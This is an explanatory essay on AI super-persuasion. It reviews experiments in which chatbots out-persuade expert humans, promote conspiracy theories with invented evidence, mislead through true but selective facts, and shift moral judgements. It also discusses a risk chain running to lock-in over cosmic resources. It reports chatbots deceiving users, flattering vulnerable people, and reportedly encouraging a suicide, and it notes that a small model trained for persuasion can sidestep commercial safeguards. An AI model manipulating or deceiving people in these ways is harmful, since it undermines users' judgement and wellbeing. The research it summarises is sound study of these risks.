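# How highly persuasive AI could harm mental health, culture and people's ability to reason about cosmic resources

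## Super-persuasion and the harms attributed to it

Super-persuasion is a hypothetical ability to change people's minds much more effectively than the most persuasive humans can. Concerns about it focus on AI chatbots, companion apps and assistants, which can talk with millions of people at once and adapt to each of them. The more immediate harms attributed to it include misleading voters, isolating users and entrenching false beliefs. A few researchers also fear that whole societies could eventually lose the ability to think clearly just when they must decide what to do with the resources of space, and that nobody could later undo the mistake.

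The evidence for these fears is uneven. Large experiments show that AI systems can already out-argue skilled people in text. No experiment has tested the claim about space, which depends on several steps of reasoning, any of which could fail.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, values or does through communication, whether or not anyone intended the change. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) deliberately leaves intent out of its definition. In one of its examples, Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check its chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language. He became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not intended the chatbot to make anyone believe this.

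Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can assess. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. They treat both as forms of persuasion. On their account, the process of manipulation is itself harmful, whatever the outcome, because it bypasses or overrides a person's judgement. Rational persuasion does not cause this harm but can still lead to a bad outcome. For example, good arguments might convince someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child who is allergic to an ingredient. They admit that the two forms are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite solid health research and shame a client's body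 in the same session.

AI systems make it even harder to separate rational persuasion from manipulation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and that participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Giving someone many true claims counts as rational persuasion and giving them many false ones comes close to manipulation, but the two may feel the same to the reader.

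### Matching people, beating experts, moving almost anyone

People use the phrase "superhuman persuasion" for very different levels of ability. An AI matches ordinary people if it persuades as well as a member of the public who has agreed to argue a case. It beats experts if it persuades better than people who do so for a living or for sport. Persuading almost anyone of almost any view, including views that would hurt them, is much harder.

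In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, current AI systems were more persuasive than crowd workers, champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations between strangers. In 2023, Burtell and Woodside had suggested that public discourse could degrade seriously if unregulated systems became more persuasive than 99% of humans. Current systems seem to have reached that level for this one kind of task, since none of the 275 individually scored humans had an estimated effect above the AI's in the main analysis. But the experiments provide no evidence that AI can persuade nearly everyone. More than half of the people who initially opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to the AI.

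*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares super-persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's own interest. The analogy conveys the size of the gap but gives no reason to think that adults are similarly vulnerable. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, gave a reason to doubt this: human ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have lost out to those who were not, so evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate people. A commenter in the forum thread *Slightly super persuasion will do* guessed on similar grounds that superhuman mathematics would arrive long before superhuman persuasion, but partly withdrew the guess because language models already argue rather well.

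Barnes also described a test for a level of persuasion between beating experts and moving almost anyone. A person is told that they will talk to an AI that can fake realistic video and may be lying, and they can talk to it for as long as they like. The system shows "highly competent persuasion" if there is about an even chance that the person will trust it above other sources for the next few days. She gave this a 15% chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods, and called her numbers "very made-up". Such a system could succeed without implanting permanent beliefs if people came back for more advice before their trust faded.

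### How experiments measure a persuasive effect

The persuasive effect is the average shift in agreement on a 0–100 scale, in percentage points, compared with people who had a neutral conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy before and after a conversation. They were randomly assigned to talk with a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic, and were not told whether their partner was human.

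Suppose that the AI-persuasion group and the neutral group both start with an average agreement of 50, and that after the conversations the persuasion group averages 64 and the neutral group 51. The persuasive effect is 64 − 51 = 13 percentage points. The persuasion group rose by 14 points, but it would presumably have risen by one point without any persuasion, as the neutral group did. Real groups never start exactly level, so the researchers use a statistical model that adjusts for each person's starting score and the issue under discussion, and allows for differences between individual persuaders.

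An effect of 13 points is an average, so it does not mean that 13% of people switched sides. Everyone might have moved by 13 points, or one person in five might have moved by 65 while the rest did not move. To know how long the change lasts, researchers also need to measure durability, the share of the effect that remains weeks or months later. If 2.6 of the 13 points remain after half a year, durability is 20%.

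A change in a slider rating is also not the same as a change in a belief that guides someone's life. Barnes pointed out that many professed beliefs mainly signal group membership, and that these are probably easier to shift and less consequential. Researchers can check for this by measuring behaviour, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in a separate experiment that let people donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Even a perfect behavioural measure would describe only the people who had the conversation. Estimating the effect on a population also requires knowing how many people encounter persuasive messages or conversations, and how often.

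### Cosmic resources and reflection

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy beyond Earth that a spacefaring civilisation could use. The best-known argument for caring about them now is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which reasoned that very advanced technology could sustain an enormous population of happy people across the reachable universe. Each year of delay therefore loses a great deal of possible good, but a catastrophe that rules out expansion would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should care more about making expansion safe than about making it fast.

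The same reasoning applies to what people do in space once they settle it. A civilisation that spread widely but used its resources for something worthless or cruel would lose at least as much as one that never left Earth. Since Earth holds a tiny share of the resources within reach, someone who accepts the argument will conclude that the choice of how to use them could matter more than any decision about Earth alone.

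The size of the stakes depends mainly on two premises. The first is that settlement on this scale is physically and practically possible. The second is that bringing additional happy people into existence is good in itself, which many people reject in favour of improving the lives of those who exist anyway. Without the second premise the stakes would be much smaller, but they would not vanish, because whoever controls such resources would also hold power over everyone else. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects governments to settle rights over asteroid mining fairly soon, and warns that their decisions could set precedents for much larger claims.

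People have to decide what cosmic resources are for through reflection, because measurement can't settle the question. Reflection means examining and revising values and beliefs before making large decisions. It depends heavily on argument, in which someone makes a case, others object, and people change their minds if the case is good. This works only if good arguments tend to win. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that once highly persuasive but unreliable AI-generated arguments are common, people are less justified in trusting any belief they reached by argument, because being convinced no longer indicates that the conclusion is true.

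### The chain from ability to permanent mistakes

Put together, the fear about cosmic resources has six links.

1. Ability: AI systems become far more persuasive than people. Randomised experiments support this up to the level of beating experts in text. Anything beyond that is a forecast.
2. Reach: persuasive systems talk to enough people, often enough. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, but that figure counts users and not attempts to persuade them.
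3. Lasting belief change: the effects survive or keep being renewed. Here too there is experimental evidence, since Hackenburg and colleagues still detected a small remnant of the AI's effect five to ten months later. They leave open whether repeated conversations add up.
4. Psychological and cultural harm: individuals become unwell, and shared norms and ideas change for the worse. The evidence includes individual cases, such as a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. A case can show that something happened without showing how common it is or what caused it. Culture is harder still, because researchers cannot assign whole societies at random.
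5. Damaged reflection: people lose the ability to examine their values well. One version is value corruption, a change in someone's values that they would reject if they understood how it came about. This link rests mainly on argument.
6. Permanent mistakes: a bad decision about cosmic resources leads to lock-in, a state in which a belief, value or institution can no longer realistically change. This rests on argument alone.

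A chain of this length may be less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each link had an 80% chance of holding once the ones before it held, the whole chain would have about a 26% chance. At 50% per link, it would have less than a 2% chance. These percentages only illustrate the arithmetic.

The calculation can also mislead in the other direction, because some paths to the final outcome skip a step. An AI would not need to persuade many people if a few held most of the power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a hypothetical AI that persuades a dictator. A population could also reason badly about its values while in good mental health, so the argument about cosmic resources does not depend on widespread mental illness, though such illness would probably make reflection worse. Harm to mental health also does not require super-persuasion, since a chatbot can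 harm a vulnerable user by agreeing with everything they say.

### Where the worry came from

Most of this causal chain was proposed before there was much data. Daniel Kokotajlo's forum essay *Persuasion Tools* (2020) considered what would happen if AI increased the persuasiveness of propaganda, recommendation feeds and chatbots faster than people improved their defences. He expected a gradual decline in collective reasoning, not mass insanity, and thought that even a modest decline would make societies worse at noticing and solving their other problems.

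Barnes, who credited many of her ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman, described the mechanism in more detail. Persuasion suits machine learning because feedback is quick and cheap. She calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to hold 30 million ten-minute conversations with a system and then report their opinions. If such training worked, ideologies could keep more of their followers and be passed on with less error, and those that spread most aggressively would gain most. In the extreme case, she pictured isolated groups that could no longer reflect together, and an "uncoordinated expansion" instead of a considered decision. She still put the whole threat at perhaps a tenth of the danger from AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. But she suspected that persuasion would be more dangerous in a world that had solved that problem without becoming philosophically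 competent.

Burtell and Woodside set out the worry in an academic paper that emphasized control. They argued that if machines held most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs could come to depend on the few who administer those machines, or on whatever the machines had an incentive to make people believe. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, took up their point that people may come to defer to systems they treat as colleagues or partners, and added that advertisers might pay to steer the systems' advice. By 2026 the subject had moved well beyond internet forums. In *AI Epistemic Risks* (2026), Yang, Casper and colleagues described AI as a risk to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Several of the paper's thirty authors run persuasion experiments.

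### A map of the harms

The early essays were mostly about effects on societies. El-Sayed and colleagues considered a wider range of possible harms from AI persuasion and sorted them into eight kinds.

| Harm | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Loss of access to money, capital or financial decisions | Personalised scams cost many people their pensions |
| Physical | Injury or death | A model persuades a user to follow a wrong treatment plan |
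| Environmental | Damage to living things, pollution, climate change | A system talks farmers into using an unsafe pesticide |
| Psychological | Damage to mental and emotional well-being | A chatbot keeps agreeing that nobody understands the user, who then avoids professional help |
| Sociocultural | Damage to social cohesion and collective flourishing | Long use of an AI companion leads to radicalisation and alienation |
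| Political | Damage to political choices, debate and institutions | An autocrat tunes a model to answer questions about the regime with misleading statistics |
| Privacy | Violation of a legal or moral right to privacy | A system persuades a user to hand over passwords |
| Autonomy | Loss of the ability to make one's own informed choices | A user relies on AI for major life decisions until their own judgement weakens |

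The map lists psychological and sociocultural harm separately, and either can occur without the other. A chatbot might worsen one person's depression without affecting the surrounding culture, or spread a prejudice through a community whose members all feel well. The damaged reflection in the chain is closest to autonomy harm, under which El-Sayed and colleagues include the decay of people's thinking skills and a growing reluctance to use them. The map does not include permanent mistakes about space.

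Many of the examples are hypothetical, and the map does not estimate how often any of the harms occurs, so it does not support the claim that AI persuasion is causing, or will cause, a mass deterioration in mental health. To test that claim, researchers would need to know how many people become unwell and how many of them would have become unwell anyway.

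## How persuasive AI systems are in experiments, and why

The ability of AI systems to change minds is by far the best supported of the six links in the chain. Some of the experiments also suggest why these systems are persuasive.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They used six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three experiments on political attitudes, each conversation was about one of ten UK policy proposals and typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers told the AI to persuade by giving facts and evidence, because earlier work had found this most effective.

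The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to world champions. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament over three weeks with 1,154 crowd workers, and about the top tenth went on to compete with the AI. The researchers also recruited elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the policy proposals they expected to argue best, and everyone else argued the same ones. In every group except the ordinary crowd workers, the best four persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more effective they were relative to the AI.

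| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
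| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, more than twice that of ordinary crowd workers. People with years of competitive debating experience closed less than half of the gap between the crowd workers and the AI.

The researchers let 43 of the debaters study the AI, because board game players have improved by studying the programs that beat them. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After this coaching, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may have done nothing. They were 6.0 points less persuasive than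 the AI in the experiment before the coaching, and 4.1 points less persuasive in the one after it.

The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 45 of the 49 groups of participants examined. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, though this may partly be because people who already agreed had less room to increase their support. Among initial opponents, 48% supported the proposal after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader.

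The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also raise more money. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

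This doesn't show that a chatbot would beat fundraisers on a doorstep, because the canvassers had to type to strangers, could not paste in prepared text, and were asking for money that the participant had only just received. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that friends, doctors and other people the listener already trusts might be more persuasive than any of the strangers in their experiments.

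### Why the AI was more persuasive

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to an AI that had to write at the debaters' length and speed. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants talked with the slower AI for about as many turns, so shorter conversations can't explain the drop.

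The researchers think speed helps because it lets the AI pack more information into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slower one made about 12. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They rated the slower AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. The drop was only about half as large for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation. They also found the slower AI more human, but this evidently did not make up for the lost information.

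The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 experimental conditions, which included both human groups and versions of the AI. The pattern was just as strong among the human groups alone. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no clear difference.

The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor than the total number of claims, accounting for 75% of the variation. This makes sense if participants can't tell which claims are accurate. If two persuaders each make 20 claims but one gets only ten right, listeners who can't spot the errors will find both about equally convincing. The count of accurate claims would wrongly predict that the more accurate persuader is much more convincing. Participants' reports support this explanation, since the share of false claims in a conversation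 had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

A correlation across the averages of 13 conditions can't show that making more claims causes more persuasion, because the conditions differ in much besides the number of claims. Debaters have more training than crowd workers, and an AI that makes 37 claims also writes longer and faster messages. The speed test is better evidence because the researchers assigned the limits at random, but those limits changed length, delay and the number of claims together. A better test would keep length and speed the same and vary only the number of claims.

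Even if the claims do cause the effect, they might do so in several ways. Each claim might persuade people a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, whatever the arguments are. This last possibility would be much closer to manipulation than the others, but Hackenburg and colleagues' data do not distinguish between the three.

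Emphatic wording is a less well supported explanation. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, linked an AI's lead over paid amateurs to its more emphatic wording. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such wording did not reduce its lead.

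### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The instruction to use facts came from an even larger project by an overlapping team. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which later appeared in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much information the models received about the user.

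| Change | Added persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power for initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them the same post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable chatbot. Among commercial models, which differ in their post-training, size made no reliable difference. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about equal in size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the gain the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

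The team also tried training for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations gave no clear gain. The Llama result means that a group without much money could build a persuasive system and ignore the safeguards on commercial ones.

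Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, given how often people worry about tailored propaganda. No method of tailoring the team tried added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the only personal information the larger project used was the participant's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A companion app that has talked with someone every day for a year would have far more information, and we can infer little from these experiments about what it could do with it.

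Psychological techniques were also disappointing. The team told some models to frame their arguments around the listener's moral values, and others to use deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen at length and exchange personal stories. Both techniques did worse than simply telling a model to be as persuasive as possible.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Across the project, automated fact-checking rated 81% of their claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure fell to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting replies for persuasiveness also raised the share of false claims in the open-source models by about two percentage points.

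The false claims may be a by-product of the AI's search for more material rather than what makes it convincing. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to fabricate information in that 2025 project, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If that holds generally, a developer could insist on accuracy without giving up much persuasive power, but one who only wants persuasion would have little reason to look for errors.

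The researchers estimated a maximum effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, by combining the most persuasive settings for every factor. Nearly 30% of the AI's claims under these settings were inaccurate.

### Elections and campaign advertising

People's views on a policy proposal they have barely thought about are probably easier to shift than their choice of president. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues therefore studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed people's preferences between candidates by more than traditional video adverts typically do.

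The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have put them on guard, but it also means that they had agreed to listen, which most voters never do for a campaign. Lin and colleagues again found that accuracy was uneven. Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims than those on the other side, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

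*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also used campaign adverts as a yardstick, comparing them with seven leading models on two issues. The models were more persuasive than the adverts. But instructing them to use information gave no overall advantage over a plain instruction, contrary to the 2025 result from the UK. Calls to action were associated with larger changes of opinion, while explicit sources and numbers were not. Because it covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the UK study, this study doesn't overturn the earlier finding. It does suggest that the importance of information varies with the model, the topic or the wording of the instruction, which is a reason not to assume that making more claims is always more persuasive.

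### Why earlier studies found a tie

Until recently, studies usually found that AI persuades about as well as people do. An early meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, pooled 121 experiments and found that AI and humans performed about equally on most outcomes. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) lists similar results for newer systems. For example, GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants, and Claude 3 Opus's arguments were about as persuasive as those written by humans.

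Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the seven studies they found that directly compared language models with humans. These covered 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, which is effectively no difference. But about three-quarters of the variation between comparisons reflected real differences rather than chance, so the AI did better in some cases and worse in others.

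One reason for the tie is that some studies used older models. The search ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The format probably matters too. In seven comparisons, participants read a single message and could not reply. Someone writing one message has time to look things up and revise, and readers see a similar amount of text from either side, so the AI's speed doesn't help. That would explain why the early studies resemble the later test in which Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and it tied with the debaters.

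Direct evidence is mixed on whether AI is more persuasive in conversation than through a single message. In the 2025 UK experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. But Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction, and neither did Hölbling and colleagues when they looked at format alone. When Hölbling and colleagues also accounted for the model and the topic, single messages did worse, but that analysis fitted five factors to 12 data points, so the difference could easily be noise.

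### Arguing for true and false conclusions

If claims persuade people whether or not they are accurate, AI should be about as persuasive when it argues for falsehoods as when it argues for truths. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

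The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The difference in size between these two shifts could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o produced similar results, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the AI corrected its own false claims.

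Such corrections also worked on average, and left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start. The AI produced large changes more often when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, the average effects of arguing for and against the theory were about equal, but 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against it, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

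In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting a theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at about 11. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not do so, and often argued against it. Even when it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it had been without the instruction to be truthful.

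The remaining effect is important because most of the AI's claims were accurate by then. The AI misled people by leaving out context, or by placing true facts side by side to suggest a false conclusion. Checking each claim would not catch this. It also complicates the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, since a conversation could deceive even if every sentence in it were relevant and true.

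The fourth experiment compared newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points. Capable models therefore differ widely in how readily they mislead people, and this seems to depend on how developers train them.

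Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory and said whether they would share it. The AI's arguments against the theory had a large effect on these posts, but its arguments for the theory had very little. People whom the AI had persuaded to believe the theory were apparently reluctant to say so in public.

Costello and colleagues had no control group that held a neutral conversation, so their figures measure only the change from before the conversation to after it. Participants had also picked theories they were unsure about, so the results do not show that an AI could persuade a firm sceptic or strengthen a committed believer's views.

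### Changing moral views

Values matter more to the worry about cosmic resources than opinions on UK policy or beliefs about aircraft trails, but there is much less evidence on whether AI can change them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) programmed one version of GPT-4o to follow deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, and another to follow utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being. In the first of two experiments, 124 participants answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and answered again, and two weeks after that they answered once more alone.

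A single answer to a dilemma is hard to interpret. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may feel strongly about the rule against killing, or may care little about the total number of deaths. Lyu and colleagues separated these two inclinations with a statistical method that combines the answers to all 20 dilemmas.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it was programmed to argue for. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to maximise well-being. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Neither chatbot measurably weakened the other inclination, so participants seem to have given more weight to one kind of reason without abandoning the other. In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the shifts also affected how people judged social and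 political policies.

The researchers interpreted the lasting effect as a sign that participants had internalised the arguments, but participants may simply have remembered their answers, since they saw the same 20 dilemmas each time and had talked each one through. The first experiment also had no group that discussed the dilemmas with a neutral chatbot, so it did not measure how much people would have shifted through discussion alone.

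The results in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) are weaker still. 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. On average, strict ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and lenient ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and the changes lasted at least two weeks.

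Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them a second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The chatbot in this experiment always pushed ratings towards the middle, so some of the change may have happened without it. Comparison with the control scenarios can't rule this out, because their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses did rule it out, but their abstract and main text give different sizes for some effects. They concluded that participants had not noticed the influence because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. That is indirect evidence at best, since people can recognise an attempt to persuade them without disliking it.

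Together, the two studies make it plausible that a conversation can shift moral judgements for at least a couple of weeks. Such a shift is not necessarily value corruption, since people have always changed their moral views by hearing arguments, often for the better. To find out whether it was, researchers would have to tell participants exactly how the chatbot had been programmed, then ask whether they still stood by their new view.

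### Finding a persuasive message

The experiments show what current systems can do, but not how much further more computing power could take them. A theoretical result bears on this question. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, modelled persuasion as a choice of facts. The persuader knows a set of true facts and wants the listener to believe some claim E. The listener updates correctly on whatever they hear. The persuader therefore looks for a selection R of the facts for which

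P(E | R) = P(E and every fact in R) ÷ P(every fact in R) ≥ p,

where p is the degree of belief that the persuader needs.

Choosing which facts to present can be hard because one fact can change what another implies. A suspect's fingerprints on a knife make guilt more likely, but they mean very little if the knife came from the suspect's own kitchen. They matter again if the suspect had denied ever owning such a knife. The persuader therefore can't just score each fact separately and use the best ones. In the worst case, they may have to consider a huge number of combinations, since ten facts allow 1,024 selections and 40 facts allow more than a trillion.

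Checking a given selection takes only one calculation. Wojtowicz argued that persuasion is therefore NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but, most computer scientists believe, no method can always find one quickly. Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than to find. Wojtowicz suggests that people accept explanations from others, even when all the information is public, because adopting a good explanation takes much less work than finding one. In this model, though, listeners check only that the facts they heard support the claim, and they can't see what the persuader left out.

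Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, points out that the original proof mistakenly sets p at 1, which requires the listener to become certain and makes the problem easy. True facts can only rule possibilities out, so the persuader should state all of them. If the full set does not make the claim certain, no smaller selection will.

Grastien's new proof for lower thresholds starts from a puzzle that computer scientists know is hard, which is to choose groups from a list so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen group. Grastien turns each group into a fact that rules out some possibilities against the claim, but also some in its favour. The threshold is so tight that the persuader must rule out every opposing possibility with facts that never rule out the same one twice. Doing this solves the puzzle, so the general problem of persuasion is at least as hard.

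This suggests that computing power has diminishing returns. If a persuader had to try every combination, a thousand times more computing power would let it consider only about ten more facts. The UK experiments show a broadly similar pattern, with each tenfold increase in computing power adding about 1.6 points. At that rate, another ten points would take roughly two million times more computing power.

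But this is not a strong argument that super-persuasion is impossible. The proof concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that picking convenient examples is sometimes easy. A persuader can also succeed without finding the best possible message. Real systems can invent facts, and real listeners don't update their beliefs perfectly. Most importantly, a system can learn which messages are promising instead of trying them all. The UK researchers' method of drafting a dozen replies and sending the most promising one already does this on a small scale, and it increased persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power would have. The theory gives a reason to doubt that computing power alone will bring unlimited persuasion, but it doesn't limit what better training could achieve.

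### Whether any result shows super-persuasion

None of these experiments shows super-persuasion in the strong sense, the ability to convince almost anyone of almost anything. The large shifts in Costello and colleagues' experiments came from people who started out undecided. Even the estimated maximum shift among opponents, 26.5 points, is only about a quarter of the 100-point scale.

The experiments also tested views that people could change with little effect on their lives. Researchers did not try to persuade participants to give up their savings, leave their families or act against their own interests, and it would be hard to do so ethically. The donation experiment came closest, but participants could lose at most £1.

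A sudden leap in persuasive power is less likely because the AI's advantage seems to come mainly from providing a lot of information quickly, not from unusual insight into people's minds. When limited to human speed, it was no more persuasive than a well-coached debater, and knowing more about the listener hardly helped. Readers can absorb only so much, so adding more claims should eventually stop making a difference. Hackenburg and colleagues also mentioned theories that people have hard psychological limits on how far they can be persuaded, but their 2025 experiments did not test those theories.

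The main reason to expect AI to be more persuasive than it was in these experiments is that they tested it under limited conditions. They mostly used text in short sessions with strangers, and the AI had little opportunity to learn about a particular person. The systems were also general-purpose chatbots with instructions or modest extra training, rather than the result of a serious effort to build the most persuasive system possible. Beth Barnes's test, in which people may talk for as long as they like to an AI that they know could be lying, would come much closer to testing the strong claim.

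## From one conversation to the beliefs of a population

The participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, and the researchers paid them for it. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to reach people and get them to talk, and any change in their beliefs has to last long enough to affect something they do. A system that beats champion debaters could therefore still have very little influence on a society.

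### Multiplying the steps

If each person has at most one conversation, the average change in a population is roughly

share reached × share of those who engage × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts.

Suppose a campaign texts 60% of adults, 5% of those talk to its chatbot, the conversation moves them by 10 points, and a fifth of that change lasts. The average adult has then moved by 0.6 × 0.05 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.06 points.

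The factors multiply, so if any one of them is tiny, the result is too. Exposure usually varies more than persuasiveness. The AI in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues was nearly three times as persuasive as an ordinary crowd worker, but one online post can have thousands of times as many readers as another. The researchers therefore expect that the number of people AI reaches may matter more for mass persuasion than how convincing it is.

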